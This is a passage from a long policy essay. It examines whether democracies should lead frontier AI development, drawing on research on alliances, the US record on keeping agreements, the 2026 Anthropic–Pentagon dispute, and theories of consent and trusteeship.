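| American AI export programme, July 2025 | No role | Minor | Main reason | Competition with China |
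| Pax Silica, December 2025 | No role | Helped | Important, with energy and minerals | Main reason, through supply chains |
| OpenAI for Countries, May 2025 | In the slogan | Minor | Main reason in the UAE | Minor |
| Anthropic's ownership rule, September 2025 | In the reasoning | No role | Anthropic gave up revenue | Main reason |
| H200 sales to China, December 2025 | No role | No role | Main reason | Limited sales to older chips |
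| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | No role | No role | No role | Stated reason, perhaps with domestic politics |

Security or money explains every decision in the table better than regime type does. None of these decisions excluded a country simply for being an autocracy. China and Russia are military rivals as well as autocracies, while friendly and useful autocracies got chips, data centres and a place in Pax Silica.

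A supporter of a democracies-first strategy could fairly reply that nobody has tried it. Most of the table covers one administration, which never claimed to follow Amodei's plan, and the one rule that came close to the strategy was withdrawn before it took effect. A later president could introduce a similar rule.

That president would face the same temptation to build in the Gulf. Carnegie points out that Australia, Canada and Norway can also supply large amounts of power. A coalition could therefore build in democracies if it was willing to find capital outside the Gulf and perhaps wait longer for the data centres.

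## Do democracies keep their commitments and restrain their own power?

The order that cut allies off from Anthropic's best models lasted less than three weeks, but a coalition with a decisive lead would need other countries to trust its promises for decades. Its own citizens would also have to trust that their governments will not turn the technology on them. Research on war, alliances and repression suggests that democracies do somewhat better than autocracies on both counts, but it is less reassuring about the United States, which would hold most of the power.

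### Peace among democracies, war with others

The best-known evidence for trusting democracies is that they almost never fight one another. Michael Doyle, an American political scientist, set out the pattern in 1983, and researchers have since tested it by comparing pairs of countries year by year. Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated in 2021 that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs to explain the pattern away. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa argued in 1995 that the effect was clear only after 1945, when most democracies shared an enemy in the Soviet Union. It is still reasonable to doubt for this reason that democracy causes the peace, though the peace has outlasted the Soviet Union by 35 years.

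The peace among well-established democracies doesn't protect other countries. Democracies have often fought autocracies and started some of those wars, including the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If a coalition of democracies gained a decisive lead in AI, most of the states that would have to trust it would not be well-established democracies, so they have little reason to be reassured by this finding.

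It also does not cover secret operations. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert and six open American attempts to replace foreign governments during the Cold War. Some of the targets were elected governments, including those of Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in the early 1970s. Dov Levin found that the United States intervened in foreign elections 81 times between 1946 and 2000, compared with 36 times for the Soviet Union and Russia.

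Defenders of the democratic peace reply that the targets were often shaky democracies and that the operations stopped short of war. They add that presidents acted in secret partly because voters might have objected. If so, public opinion restrains a government only when the public knows what it is doing. AI could weaken that restraint, since a cyberattack or an influence campaign run by AI agents would involve far fewer people who might reveal it.

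### Do democratic allies honour their promises?

In a 1996 article, Kurt Gaubatz found that military alliances between democracies lasted longer than those between autocracies or those that mixed the two. Brett Ashley Leeds and two colleagues compared what allies did when war came with what their treaties required, and found in 2000 that allies had kept their commitments about three-quarters of the time. An earlier study had put the figure at 27%, but it had counted allies as unreliable for staying out of wars that their treaties did not cover.

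In a 2003 study of alliances from 1816 to 1944, Leeds found that democracies were less likely than other states to break their promises. She also found that major powers were more likely to break them, probably because they depend less on any one ally. A democratic superpower therefore has one trait that makes it more reliable and another that makes it less so.

Charles Lipson explained the democratic advantage in *Reliable Partners* (2003). Democracies argue about foreign policy in public, so a partner can see whether a promise has real support. New leaders take power by known rules and inherit their predecessors' obligations. Constitutions make sudden policy changes harder. Leaders who break their word also face "audience costs", meaning that voters punish them.

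Michael Tomz measured these costs in a survey experiment published in 2007. He told some Americans that a president had threatened to stop an invasion and then done nothing, and told others that the president had stayed out from the beginning. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher for the president who had made the empty threat. But Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that voters were more forgiving when a president said new information had changed the decision, and a president who wanted to stop sharing AI could nearly always point to some.

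However, Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004) that democracies were less likely than other states to come to their allies' aid in actual conflicts. They argue that this is because democracies are designed to let people change their minds. Leaders leave office regularly, and the groups that wanted an alliance may have lost interest or power by the time honoring it requires sacrifice.

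A majority can even shift without any voter changing their mind. Suppose three equal groups of voters disagree about a promise to share AI with poorer countries:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keep the promise | Pay half | Pay nothing |
| B | Pay half | Pay nothing | Keep the promise |
| C | Pay nothing | Keep the promise | Pay half |

Of three groups, two prefer keeping the promise to paying half, two prefer paying half to paying nothing, and two prefer paying nothing to keeping the promise. A politician can therefore always find a majority to replace the current policy.

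The two sides disagree partly because they count different things. Leeds asks whether a state did what its treaty required, while Gartzke and Gleditsch ask whether it came to its ally's aid. A careful state could do well on the first test and badly on the second by promising little. Democracies do seem to be careful in this way, since Daina Chiba, Jesse Johnson and Leeds found in 2015 that they tend to prefer alliances with limited obligations, such as a duty to consult. A promise to share the benefits of AI for decades would be much broader than the promises democracies have usually kept.

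A later study by Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel tested the worry about turnover using alliances between 1919 and 1989. An autocracy's alliances were more likely to break when a leader with a different base of support took over, while such a change made little difference in democracies. On balance, the research slightly favours democracies as treaty partners, but it gives weaker support to the idea that any particular democracy will keep a burdensome promise.

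### The American record

The United States has left several major agreements since 2001, usually after a change of president.

| Agreement | Joined or signed | US departure | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | 2002 | Gave six months' notice, as the treaty allowed |
| Iran nuclear agreement | 2015 | 2018 | Inspectors had reported that Iran was complying |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1987 | 2019 | Accused Russia of cheating, and NATO allies agreed |
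| Open Skies Treaty | 1992 | 2020 | Several allies objected |
| Paris climate agreement | 2016 | 2020 and 2026 | Rejoined in 2021, then left again |
| World Health Organization | 1948 | 2026 | An earlier withdrawal had been cancelled in 2021 |

Most of these exits were lawful. The United States used a treaty's own exit clause or, with Iran, left an agreement that was not legally binding. Counts of broken treaties would therefore miss much of this record. But an outsider that had closed its AI programme in return for benefits would lose them whether or not the exit was lawful, and six months' notice would help it little.

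The Iran agreement is the closest parallel to the AI bargain. Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium and accepted inspections in return for sanctions relief. President Obama never submitted the agreement to the Senate as a treaty. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". As Lipson describes, democratic openness let Iran see how weak the promise was. Iran accepted the deal anyway, and President Trump withdrew in 2018 and restored the sanctions. Iran began exceeding the agreed limits a year later, and in June 2025 American aircraft bombed its nuclear sites.

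Libya is another warning to outsiders. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 in exchange for better relations with the West. In 2011 NATO's air campaign helped rebels overthrow him. Gaddafi's forces were threatening to massacre civilians in Benghazi, which gave NATO a serious reason to act, and nobody had promised to keep him in power. Even so, North Korea cited the case as proof that disarming is a mistake.

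Close allies have had less to fear, but they have still faced tariffs and threats from the United States. In March 2025 Trump put 25% tariffs on most goods from Canada and Mexico, despite a trade agreement he had signed, though he soon exempted goods that met the agreement's rules. In April he put wider tariffs on Japan, South Korea and the European Union. In January 2026 he threatened eight European countries with new tariffs unless Denmark let the United States buy Greenland. One of the eight was the Netherlands, which makes the lithography machines that the coalition's chip supply depends on. He withdrew the threat within days and ruled out using force.

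American institutions have restrained presidents to some extent. The Supreme Court held in February 2026 that the emergency law behind many of the tariffs did not authorise them, although Trump quickly imposed others under different laws. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without its approval or a two-thirds vote of the Senate. A coalition could ask Congress to protect an AI agreement in the same way, which would be a better safeguard than a president's signature.

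Without such a law, even a small risk at each election would add up. A 20-year promise spans five presidential elections. If each election carries a 15% chance of producing a president who abandons the promise, it has only a 44% chance of lasting. Cutting the risk to 5% raises that to 77%. These percentages are hypothetical, but they show why a country can be fairly reliable from year to year and still can't be relied on to keep a long agreement.

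### Reliable compared with whom?

A defender of American leadership can reply that outsiders have to compare the United States with China, not with an ideal partner. China detained two Canadians for nearly three years after Canada arrested a Huawei executive in 2018. In 2020 it imposed a security law on Hong Kong that, according to Britain, broke the 1984 Sino-British Joint Declaration. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which factories around the world need. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) cites China's support for Russia and its use of economic dependence as a weapon, but also describes Europe's relations with Washington as frayed.

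Polls give this defence only moderate support. In early 2025 ISEAS, a Singaporean institute, asked experts and officials in Southeast Asia which power their region should side with if it had to choose. The United States beat China by 52% to 48%, after narrowly losing the year before. Most of the polling took place before the new tariffs. Later that spring the Pew Research Center found that, in ten rich countries it surveys regularly, the share of people with a favourable view of the United States had fallen from about half to about a third. China's share had risen to nearly the same level. These figures measure whether people like a country, not whether they find it predictable, but in January 2026 Prime Minister Carney said in Beijing that Canada's relationship with China had recently been more predictable than its relationship with the United States.

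Governments' behaviour looks more favourable to Washington. Allies have stayed in NATO and promised to spend more on defence. Japan and South Korea have pledged hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in the United States, but they did so to get lower tariffs. Negele and colleagues report that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure and depends on American security guarantees. Countries with so few alternatives would probably stay close to the United States whether or not they trusted it.

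### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A dispute in 2026 tested whether the American government would accept limits on its use of AI. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI selects and attacks targets by itself.

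The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail what followed. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

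On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Anthropic is both essential and a danger to national security.

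Anthropic refused. On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Days later he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

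Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, which ruled in opposite ways. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government in August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The official justification was a four-page memo that an under secretary wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. The under secretary warned in the memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, but the evidence showed that the company could not access or shut off models it had already delivered. Two days after signing the memo, the same official emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

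In Washington, two of three appeals judges upheld the other designation on 25 September. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) points out that Anthropic builds some restrictions into Claude itself, and that these had stopped the model from doing tasks government users requested. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. The majority thought the department could reasonably doubt that Claude would work when needed. It rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions.

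Differences between the two laws help explain the split. The law before Judge Lin concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, while the one before the Washington court refers to "any person". But the courts also disagreed about the government's motive, which the difference in wording doesn't explain. Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* (Whitford, 2026) reported that she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

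On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own supply chain, but the government-wide ban and the wider boycott by contractors remain blocked.

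The government has a serious democratic argument. Voters elect a president and Congress to decide how the country fights, and Anthropic is not elected. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Amodei agreed in February that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The government's position depends on those uses being lawful, which is a weakness if the law has not caught up with what AI can do.

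The government could also have bought from another supplier, as Judge Lin said it was free to do. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the concerns Anthropic did. A company's contract is therefore a weak safeguard for the public even if courts protect the company, because the government can choose a supplier with fewer scruples.

Still, the case shows restraints that an autocracy lacks. Anthropic kept criticising the government, sued it and won an order that the government obeyed for more than five months. Former judges, retired officers and employees of rival AI companies filed briefs supporting it. In China, regulators halted Ant Group's record share sale in 2020, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. Ma did not go to court and largely disappeared from public life. But a less wealthy American company might also have given in. Anthropic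 told the court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone.

### Are Amodei's safeguards in law?

Amodei wants rules that would bind a democratic government whichever company it buys AI from. In January 2026 he proposed limits on domestic surveillance and propaganda, and suggested enforcing them through new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He was less categorical about autonomous weapons, which could help defend a democracy. His main fear was that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

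In his June essay, Amodei turned these concerns into four proposals. None was federal law when he published it, although existing rules covered parts of them.

| Proposal | Existing American rule | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Make autonomous weapons answer to courts, legislation and senior human commanders | A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | The department can rewrite its own directive, and no outside body has an off switch |
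| Ban fully autonomous weapons at home | The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 limits the use of troops as police | The act has exceptions and does not apply to ordinary police forces |
| Stop agencies from buying Americans' data for bulk analysis | Police usually need a warrant to demand a person's phone location history from a carrier | Agencies can buy similar data from brokers |
| Give people facing government action AI as capable as the government's | Criminal defendants have a right to a lawyer | No one has a right to comparable AI |

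For autonomous weapons, Amodei suggests giving a legal review panel or the courts an off switch, training the systems to seek out and obey legitimate oversight, or both. Training is the riskier option, since developers cannot yet guarantee that AI systems will behave as intended. An off switch is easier to check, but the panel or court would have to learn about an unlawful order in time to use the switch.

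Congress came closest to restricting government purchases of personal data in April 2024, when the House voted 219 to 199 to require a warrant for many of them. The Biden administration opposed the bill, and the Senate never voted on it. Presidents of both parties have wanted to keep the power to buy this data without a warrant, so a change of president might not be enough to end it.

Democracies do sometimes correct such abuses. The National Security Agency secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk for years before Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. An appeals court ruled the programme unlawful in May 2015, and Congress replaced it with a narrower system that year. The correction took more than a decade and began only after a leak, so a similar process may be too slow for AI.

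The safeguards would do little to protect people abroad. The Decoder reports that Amodei still wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Autocratic governments would therefore have the same reason to distrust the coalition as under his 2024 plan.

### The average democracy and the one that leads

Christian Davenport and David Armstrong found in 2004 that becoming more democratic reduces a government's violence against its own people only once the country passes a fairly high level of democracy. The United States has long been above that level by most measures, but in 2025 it scored lower than it had in decades. The protection that democracies provide on average may therefore weaken in the United States, where it matters most.

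Other democracies have different laws. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the dispute could not have taken the same form in Europe. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring and most live facial recognition by police in public places, but it exempts military, defence and national security uses, so it would not have settled the question of autonomous weapons. European governments may be more restrained than the US government, but they have also had much less frontier AI to misuse.

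The other members of a coalition could not easily make up for an unreliable leader. Britain, France and Germany stayed in the Iran nuclear agreement after the United States withdrew in 2018, and they tried to keep trade flowing. Their companies left Iran anyway because they could not risk losing access to American banks and customers. An AI coalition would have the same weakness if American companies supplied all the best models. Even if Japan and the Netherlands kept every promise, an outsider could still lose the benefits because of a decision in Washington.

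## Does democratic government justify a greater right to build AI?

A country can break promises and still have a better claim to build frontier AI than its rivals do. Democratic government might support any of three claims, from weakest to strongest. It might give people elsewhere a reason to prefer that a democracy leads. It might justify a temporary trust, in which democracies hold the lead on everyone's behalf and accept duties in return. Or it might give democracies an exclusive right, so that an autocracy would do wrong simply by building. Supporters rarely say which claim they are making, and they rely on three different arguments.

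### Democracies would use AI better

The most common argument is about results:

1. Whoever leads in frontier AI will have great power over other people.
2. Democracies are likelier than autocracies to use that power well.
3. Great power should go to those likeliest to use it well.
4. So democracies have a greater right to build frontier AI.

Research on war, alliances and repression gives some support to the claim that democracies would use the power better (premise 2). But it uses regime type as a proxy, an easily observed fact that stands in for one that is hard to observe. Car insurers use age in the same way. They charge young drivers more because they cannot watch each one drive, and age matters much less once a driver accepts a tracking device.

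An invented example shows when the proxy is useful. Suppose 80% of democracies and 30% of autocracies would use frontier AI responsibly, and inspectors who examine a state's conduct reach the right verdict 90% of the time. Of 100 autocracies, 30 are responsible, and 27 of those pass. Seven of the other 70 pass by mistake, so 27 of the 34 autocracies that pass, or 79%, are responsible. The table also shows the results if inspectors are right only 60% of the time.

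| Chance that the state is responsible | Democracy | Autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has inspected it | 80% | 30% |
| It passed a 90% reliable inspection | 97% | 79% |
| It failed a 90% reliable inspection | 31% | 5% |
| It passed a 60% reliable inspection | 86% | 39% |
| It failed a 60% reliable inspection | 73% | 22% |

For now, regime type is some evidence of whether a government can be trusted to build AI, because governments cannot yet see much of what happens inside one another's AI labs. If inspections are poor, a democracy that fails is still much more trustworthy than an autocracy that passes. If inspections are good, an autocracy that passes is about as trustworthy as an uninspected democracy, and a democracy that fails is about as risky as an uninspected autocracy.

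Supporters can add that inspectors see only how a government behaves today, not how it would behave once nobody could resist it. Courts, elections and a free press might still restrain it then. This is a good reason to look at institutions as well as conduct, but the same point weakens the evidence for democracies, because all of that evidence comes from countries that others could resist.

Some writers have looked for a better proxy than democracy. In *A Duty to Prevent*, Feinstein and Slaughter (2004) proposed a collective duty to stop rulers "without internal checks on their power" from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They complained that existing rules treat North Korea like Norway, and pointed out that gun control bans the most dangerous weapons and also puts tighter limits on people with criminal records. In a closed society, nobody at home can stop a reckless ruler,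 and outsiders may discover the danger too late.

Feinstein and Slaughter denied that they were separating democracies from other states, though a shorter piece on Slaughter's website, *The duty to prevent*, refers to stopping "non-democratic regimes". For AI, a state's internal checks are a better test than whether it is a democracy, because they directly affect whether anyone could stop a leader from misusing the technology. This test would also count against a democracy whose legislature had stopped controlling its president. V-Dem found that the largest American decline in 2025 was in this kind of legislative control.

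But the duty would not have applied to China, even under Mao. Feinstein and Slaughter limited it to cases where acting on it would do some good, which they thought included Kim Jong Il's North Korea. This practical reason for excluding China is stronger for AI, because China is much more powerful than it was in 2004 and is the main country that a democracies-first strategy aims to hold back.

Even if democracies are more likely to use power well, that does not by itself give them a right to it. A surgeon's excellent record is a good reason to choose that surgeon, but it does not entitle the surgeon to operate on someone who has not agreed. The political scientist Christian Reus-Smit argued in 2001 that liberal scholars of international relations had focused so much on explaining how states behave that they neglected the moral side of liberalism. Simpson (2016), in *The End of the End of History*,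 cites him when complaining that many claims about what liberal states should do rest only on findings about how states behave.

### Elected governments have consent

Consent is the basis of another argument. Anthropic writes that the political systems in which companies build the most advanced AI will shape its rules, and that this responsibility "should rest with democratically elected governments". Spelled out, the argument runs:

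1. A government needs people's consent before it makes momentous and dangerous decisions for them.
2. Elected governments have their people's consent in a way that autocracies do not.
3. So elected governments have a standing to build frontier AI that autocracies lack.

American voters have consented to frontier AI only in a weak sense. Private companies decided to build it, and no federal law required them to get permission first. But voters can elect a Congress that would stop these companies, a power Chinese citizens don't have.

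The larger problem is that Americans are only about 4% of the people whom a loss of control over AI would endanger. An election in the United States can authorise the government to take risks with American lives, but not with Brazilian or Indonesian ones.

Political theorists often approach this question through the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, illustrate it with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, benefiting some regions but causing worse storms in others. Even if every American approved, people in the stormier places would have had no say.

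Robert Dahl, an American political scientist who helped to popularise the principle in 1970, thought it was probably the best general rule for deciding whom to include. He also saw that it could extend voting rights across borders. A friend in Latin America told him, half seriously, that people there should take part in American elections. Robert Goodin accepted something close to that conclusion in 2007, arguing that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on any decision that might affect them.

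This would be unworkable if applied to every decision, since almost any large policy affects somebody abroad. A version limited to people's most important interests is more plausible, and a risk of human extinction would qualify however the limit was drawn. Foreigners could also have some influence without a vote. For example, a government might have to study how its decision would affect them, or let them speak before it decides. For frontier AI, that could mean giving other countries the results of safety tests and a seat on the panel that reviews a dangerous training run.

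Abizadeh's *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) reaches a similar conclusion from a narrower principle, the democratic idea that a state must justify its power to the people it coerces. Border guards coerce foreigners too, so a democracy owes foreigners a justification for its border policy, through institutions in which they can take part. Abizadeh also argues that a people cannot decide by vote who belongs to it, because someone would first have to decide who could vote. This is his reply to the objection that democracy means self-government by a particular people.

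The two principles cover different dangers. A company that builds a model nobody can control endangers foreigners without coercing them, so only the all-affected principle gives them a say. A coalition that used a decisive lead to dictate terms would coerce outsiders, so both principles would apply. Chip controls are harder to classify. Refusing to sell one's own chips looks like an ordinary choice, but threatening foreign companies that supply China is closer to what Abizadeh means by coercion. David Miller, an Oxford political theorist, replied to him in 2010 that keeping someone out of a country is not coercion if they have enough other options, and a defender of chip controls could argue the same about denying someone chips.

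*Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024) argues that the principle of giving a say to people subject to a law works best as part of the all-affected principle. If that is right, the classification would matter less, because foreigners would have a claim to a say whether or not anyone had coerced them.

Supporters of a democratic lead can reasonably answer that foreigners would have to speak through their governments, many of which do not represent them. Giving the Chinese government a voice on behalf of 1.4 billion people would not mean those people had consented. And not every foreigner would want to stop the work, since people who need new medicines have an interest in getting them soon.

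These replies show that global consent is hard to obtain, but not that American consent can replace it. China has no authority to endanger Americans either. Under the argument from standing, then, elected governments have a better claim to speak for their own people, and everyone who builds frontier AI has a duty to the rest of the world.

### AI could make autocracy permanent

The last argument concerns a disaster that nobody could undo:

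1. Autocracies have often fallen because rulers depended on people who could refuse to obey.
2. Powerful AI could end that dependence and make an autocracy permanent.
3. A permanent autocracy would be so bad that other states may act to prevent it.
4. The only way to prevent it is to keep autocracies from building frontier AI.
5. So only democracies may build frontier AI.

Even a serious chance that AI would make autocracy permanent (premise 2) would justify precautions, so the argument does not depend on proving that it would. Its weak point is the claim that only a monopoly on building would work (premise 4). North's objection to Amodei's 2024 essay, that autocrats can do great harm even with primitive AI, applies here too. An autocracy that never trained a frontier model could still become very hard to overthrow by using models it had bought or downloaded.

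The fear of irreversible tyranny is also partly a reason to spread power out, because a sole builder of frontier AI might itself become autocratic. Abizadeh discusses an old liberal argument for having many states instead of one: if one country falls under a tyrant, others can offer refuge and help bring about change. If only one coalition had frontier AI and its leader stopped being a democracy, the world would have fewer ways to recover.

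Spreading AI development across more states also has dangers. More builders mean more chances for one to lose control of a model, and a hostile autocracy with the best AI might conquer its neighbours. Supporters of a democratic lead can reasonably use these dangers to argue for strong defences and for limits on how many states build, but neither danger shows that regime type should decide which states may build.

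Amodei (2026) himself suggests a better standard in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he asks governments regulating companies to avoid collateral damage and to "impose the least burden necessary to get the job done". He accepts that stronger action may become necessary, but wants clearer evidence of a concrete danger first. The standard suits states as well. To prevent repression, a coalition could start by refusing to sell or maintain surveillance systems and by inspecting large chip purchases.

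These measures might fail, because the same chips can run a general-purpose model to read hospital records or citizens' private messages. If inspectors could not tell what a government was doing with its chips, withholding chips could be the mildest measure that worked. But the risk of repression would then be the justification, so a coalition would have to withhold chips from an elected government that presented the same risk. It could also supply an autocracy that let inspectors confirm it was not using the chips for repression.

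### Must a state be democratic to be an equal?

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that liberal democracies should tolerate "decent" peoples, who lack full democracy but are not aggressive, respect basic human rights, and consult the groups that make up their society. This position is more tolerant than a democracies-first strategy would be. Rawls's imaginary example of a decent people, Kazanistan, reserves its highest offices for Muslims but tolerates other religions and lets minorities object to government policy.

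Rawls thought that liberal democracies should accept such peoples as equals, and that treating them as inferior would cause bitterness and make them less likely to reform on their own. He even thought a liberal government should not offer them subsidies to become more liberal. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's 2024 plan, which offered AI benefits in return for help in promoting democracy.

He was much harsher towards "outlaw states", which are aggressive or violate human rights. He thought liberal peoples should keep some nuclear weapons to stop outlaw states from obtaining and using their own. On this view, China's treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang could justify denying it frontier AI, but its lack of competitive elections would not be enough.

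Critics have attacked this position from both sides. Kok-Chor Tan, a political philosopher, argued that Rawls tolerates governments at the expense of the dissenters who live under them. Valenzuela-Vermehren, a scholar at the Universidad Católica de Temuco in Chile, argues that Rawls still defines legitimacy in liberal political terms. He contrasts Rawls with the sixteenth-century theologian Francisco de Vitoria, who considered a state legitimate if it upheld universal principles of justice, whatever its form of government. Vitoria's standard is closer to a conduct test, though people would still disagree about what justice requires.

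The terms for the wider dispute come from the international lawyer Gerry Simpson. His *Two liberalisms* (2001) contrasts "Charter liberalism", named after the UN Charter, which treats states as equals however they are governed, with "liberal anti-pluralism", which would give some states fewer rights because they are illiberal. An exclusive right for democracies to build AI would be a clear case of liberal anti-pluralism.

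Simpson later admitted that he had drawn the contrast too sharply. The UN Charter also lets the Security Council override a state's sovereignty, and liberals who want to intervene in other countries often resist interference in their own. Simpson has also written a history of how international law since the early nineteenth century has combined formal equality with special privileges for great powers. Special privileges in AI would therefore have precedent. But China and Russia hold the Security Council veto along with three democracies.

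Simpson also doubts that dividing states into liberal and illiberal ones predicts much, since many governments that violate human rights comply with trade agreements. In *The End of the End of History*, he discusses a proposal by another legal scholar, Isobel Roele, to single out states that persistently ignore the Security Council's demands. Roele thinks China and Russia would be more likely to support action on that basis than action based on liberal values. A similar AI rule might punish states that repeatedly refuse inspections.

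Reus-Smit warned in 2005 that plans to give democracies special rights to use force would bring back a formal hierarchy among states. Supporters could answer that rights belong to people, and that equality among states often protects dictators. That is a fair point about a dictator's power at home, but equality also protects the people of weaker countries from the mistakes of stronger ones, including AI accidents they had no part in causing.

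### The people who live under autocracies

Anthropic says that its concern is authoritarian power and that it deeply respects the Chinese people, but the policies it supports also affect Chinese people and businesses outside the government. Chip controls make computing scarcer for Chinese hospitals as well as for the security services, and Anthropic's ownership rule excludes Chinese companies wherever they operate.

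Exclusion may still protect people. If a shortage of chips meant that the police could analyse fewer phone calls, dissidents and minorities would benefit even though their own AI services were also worse. But this depends on who gets the remaining chips. A government that puts its security first would probably supply the police before the hospitals, so ordinary people would bear most of the shortage. The United Nations embargo on Iraq in the 1990s impoverished much of the population and left Saddam Hussein in power.

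Feinstein and Slaughter argued that the danger comes from rulers rather than states, and suggested penalizing rulers, their associates and their families. It is easier to control who uses AI services than who uses chips. A company can offer medical advice or teaching to people in a country while refusing to serve its police, although the government may block the service or demand the users' data.

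A limit on building also harms people much less than a limit on use. Few people in Egypt or Vietnam would lose much if their country agreed never to train a frontier model, as long as they could use other countries' models on fair terms, but people there would lose a great deal if their form of government kept them from using good AI at all. In China, which has strong AI companies, a limit on building would do more harm to jobs and national security, but people would still have capable models.

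No one can be sure which policy people in autocracies would choose, and surveys are a poor guide in countries that punish dissent. Some people may most want protection from their own government, while others may fear foreign domination more. A coalition that claims to act for them should at least publish who loses access under its rules and let exiles, independent researchers and ordinary users challenge those rules.

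### A trust that someone can enforce

None of the three arguments justifies an exclusive right. A coalition might be justified in stopping a particular autocracy from building if it had good evidence of a grave danger and milder measures had failed, but the same evidence would also justify stopping a reckless democracy.

However, there is good reason to prefer democratic leadership while conduct is hard to check. If the only choice were between two otherwise similar governments, and one faced free elections and independent courts, people in other countries would usually be safer with that one in the lead. This preference could change if inspections improved or either government changed.

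Democracies would have more duties if they held a greater right to build AI as a temporary trust. In law, a trustee manages property for other people, has to account to them, and normally may not profit from the position without permission. Colonial powers also called themselves trustees, so the word alone is not reassuring. People outside the democracies would need a way to enforce these duties.

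In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed an accountability scheme for preventive war, which means attacking to stop a threat that is not yet imminent. A state that wanted to attack would first sign a contract with a diverse group of states and present its evidence to the Security Council. It would agree in advance to let an impartial body judge its claims and conduct afterwards, and would face penalties if the body found against it. States that had blocked action would also have to answer for their judgement. If the Council refused, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar safeguards.

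Powerful states might refuse to pay the penalties, so Buchanan and Keohane suggested that they put assets in escrow before acting. An AI coalition could do the same with money or chips. Before cutting off a country, it would have to show why, and a panel that included outsiders would later check whether the danger had been real. If it had not, the country would receive compensation from the escrow. European governments that lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 could have taken their complaint to such a panel.

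Buchanan and Keohane later became sceptical of using a democratic coalition as the fallback. They pointed out that elections make leaders answer to their own citizens, who may care little about the foreigners whose lives are at stake. Like the critics of McCain's League, they expected China and Russia to react badly, and they feared that cooperation on trade and climate change would suffer. An AI coalition would face both problems, and it would need China's cooperation to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

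A trust would therefore need to give its beneficiaries real power over the trustee, and to end on a set date or when a set condition was met. A natural condition would be that inspectors could reliably tell which states were building AI safely and refraining from repression, since democracies would then have little reason to keep a privilege based on their form of government. Democracies have a claim to be preferred as leaders, but they cannot fairly call themselves trustees until they accept such an arrangement.

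## Is the case for democratic leadership self-serving?

A trustee normally may not profit from the trust, but the companies that want democracies to lead in AI would make a great deal of money if that happened. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as a year earlier, according to CNBC figures quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). Its chief executive is also the best-known advocate of keeping advanced chips from the company's Chinese competitors.

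### The charge

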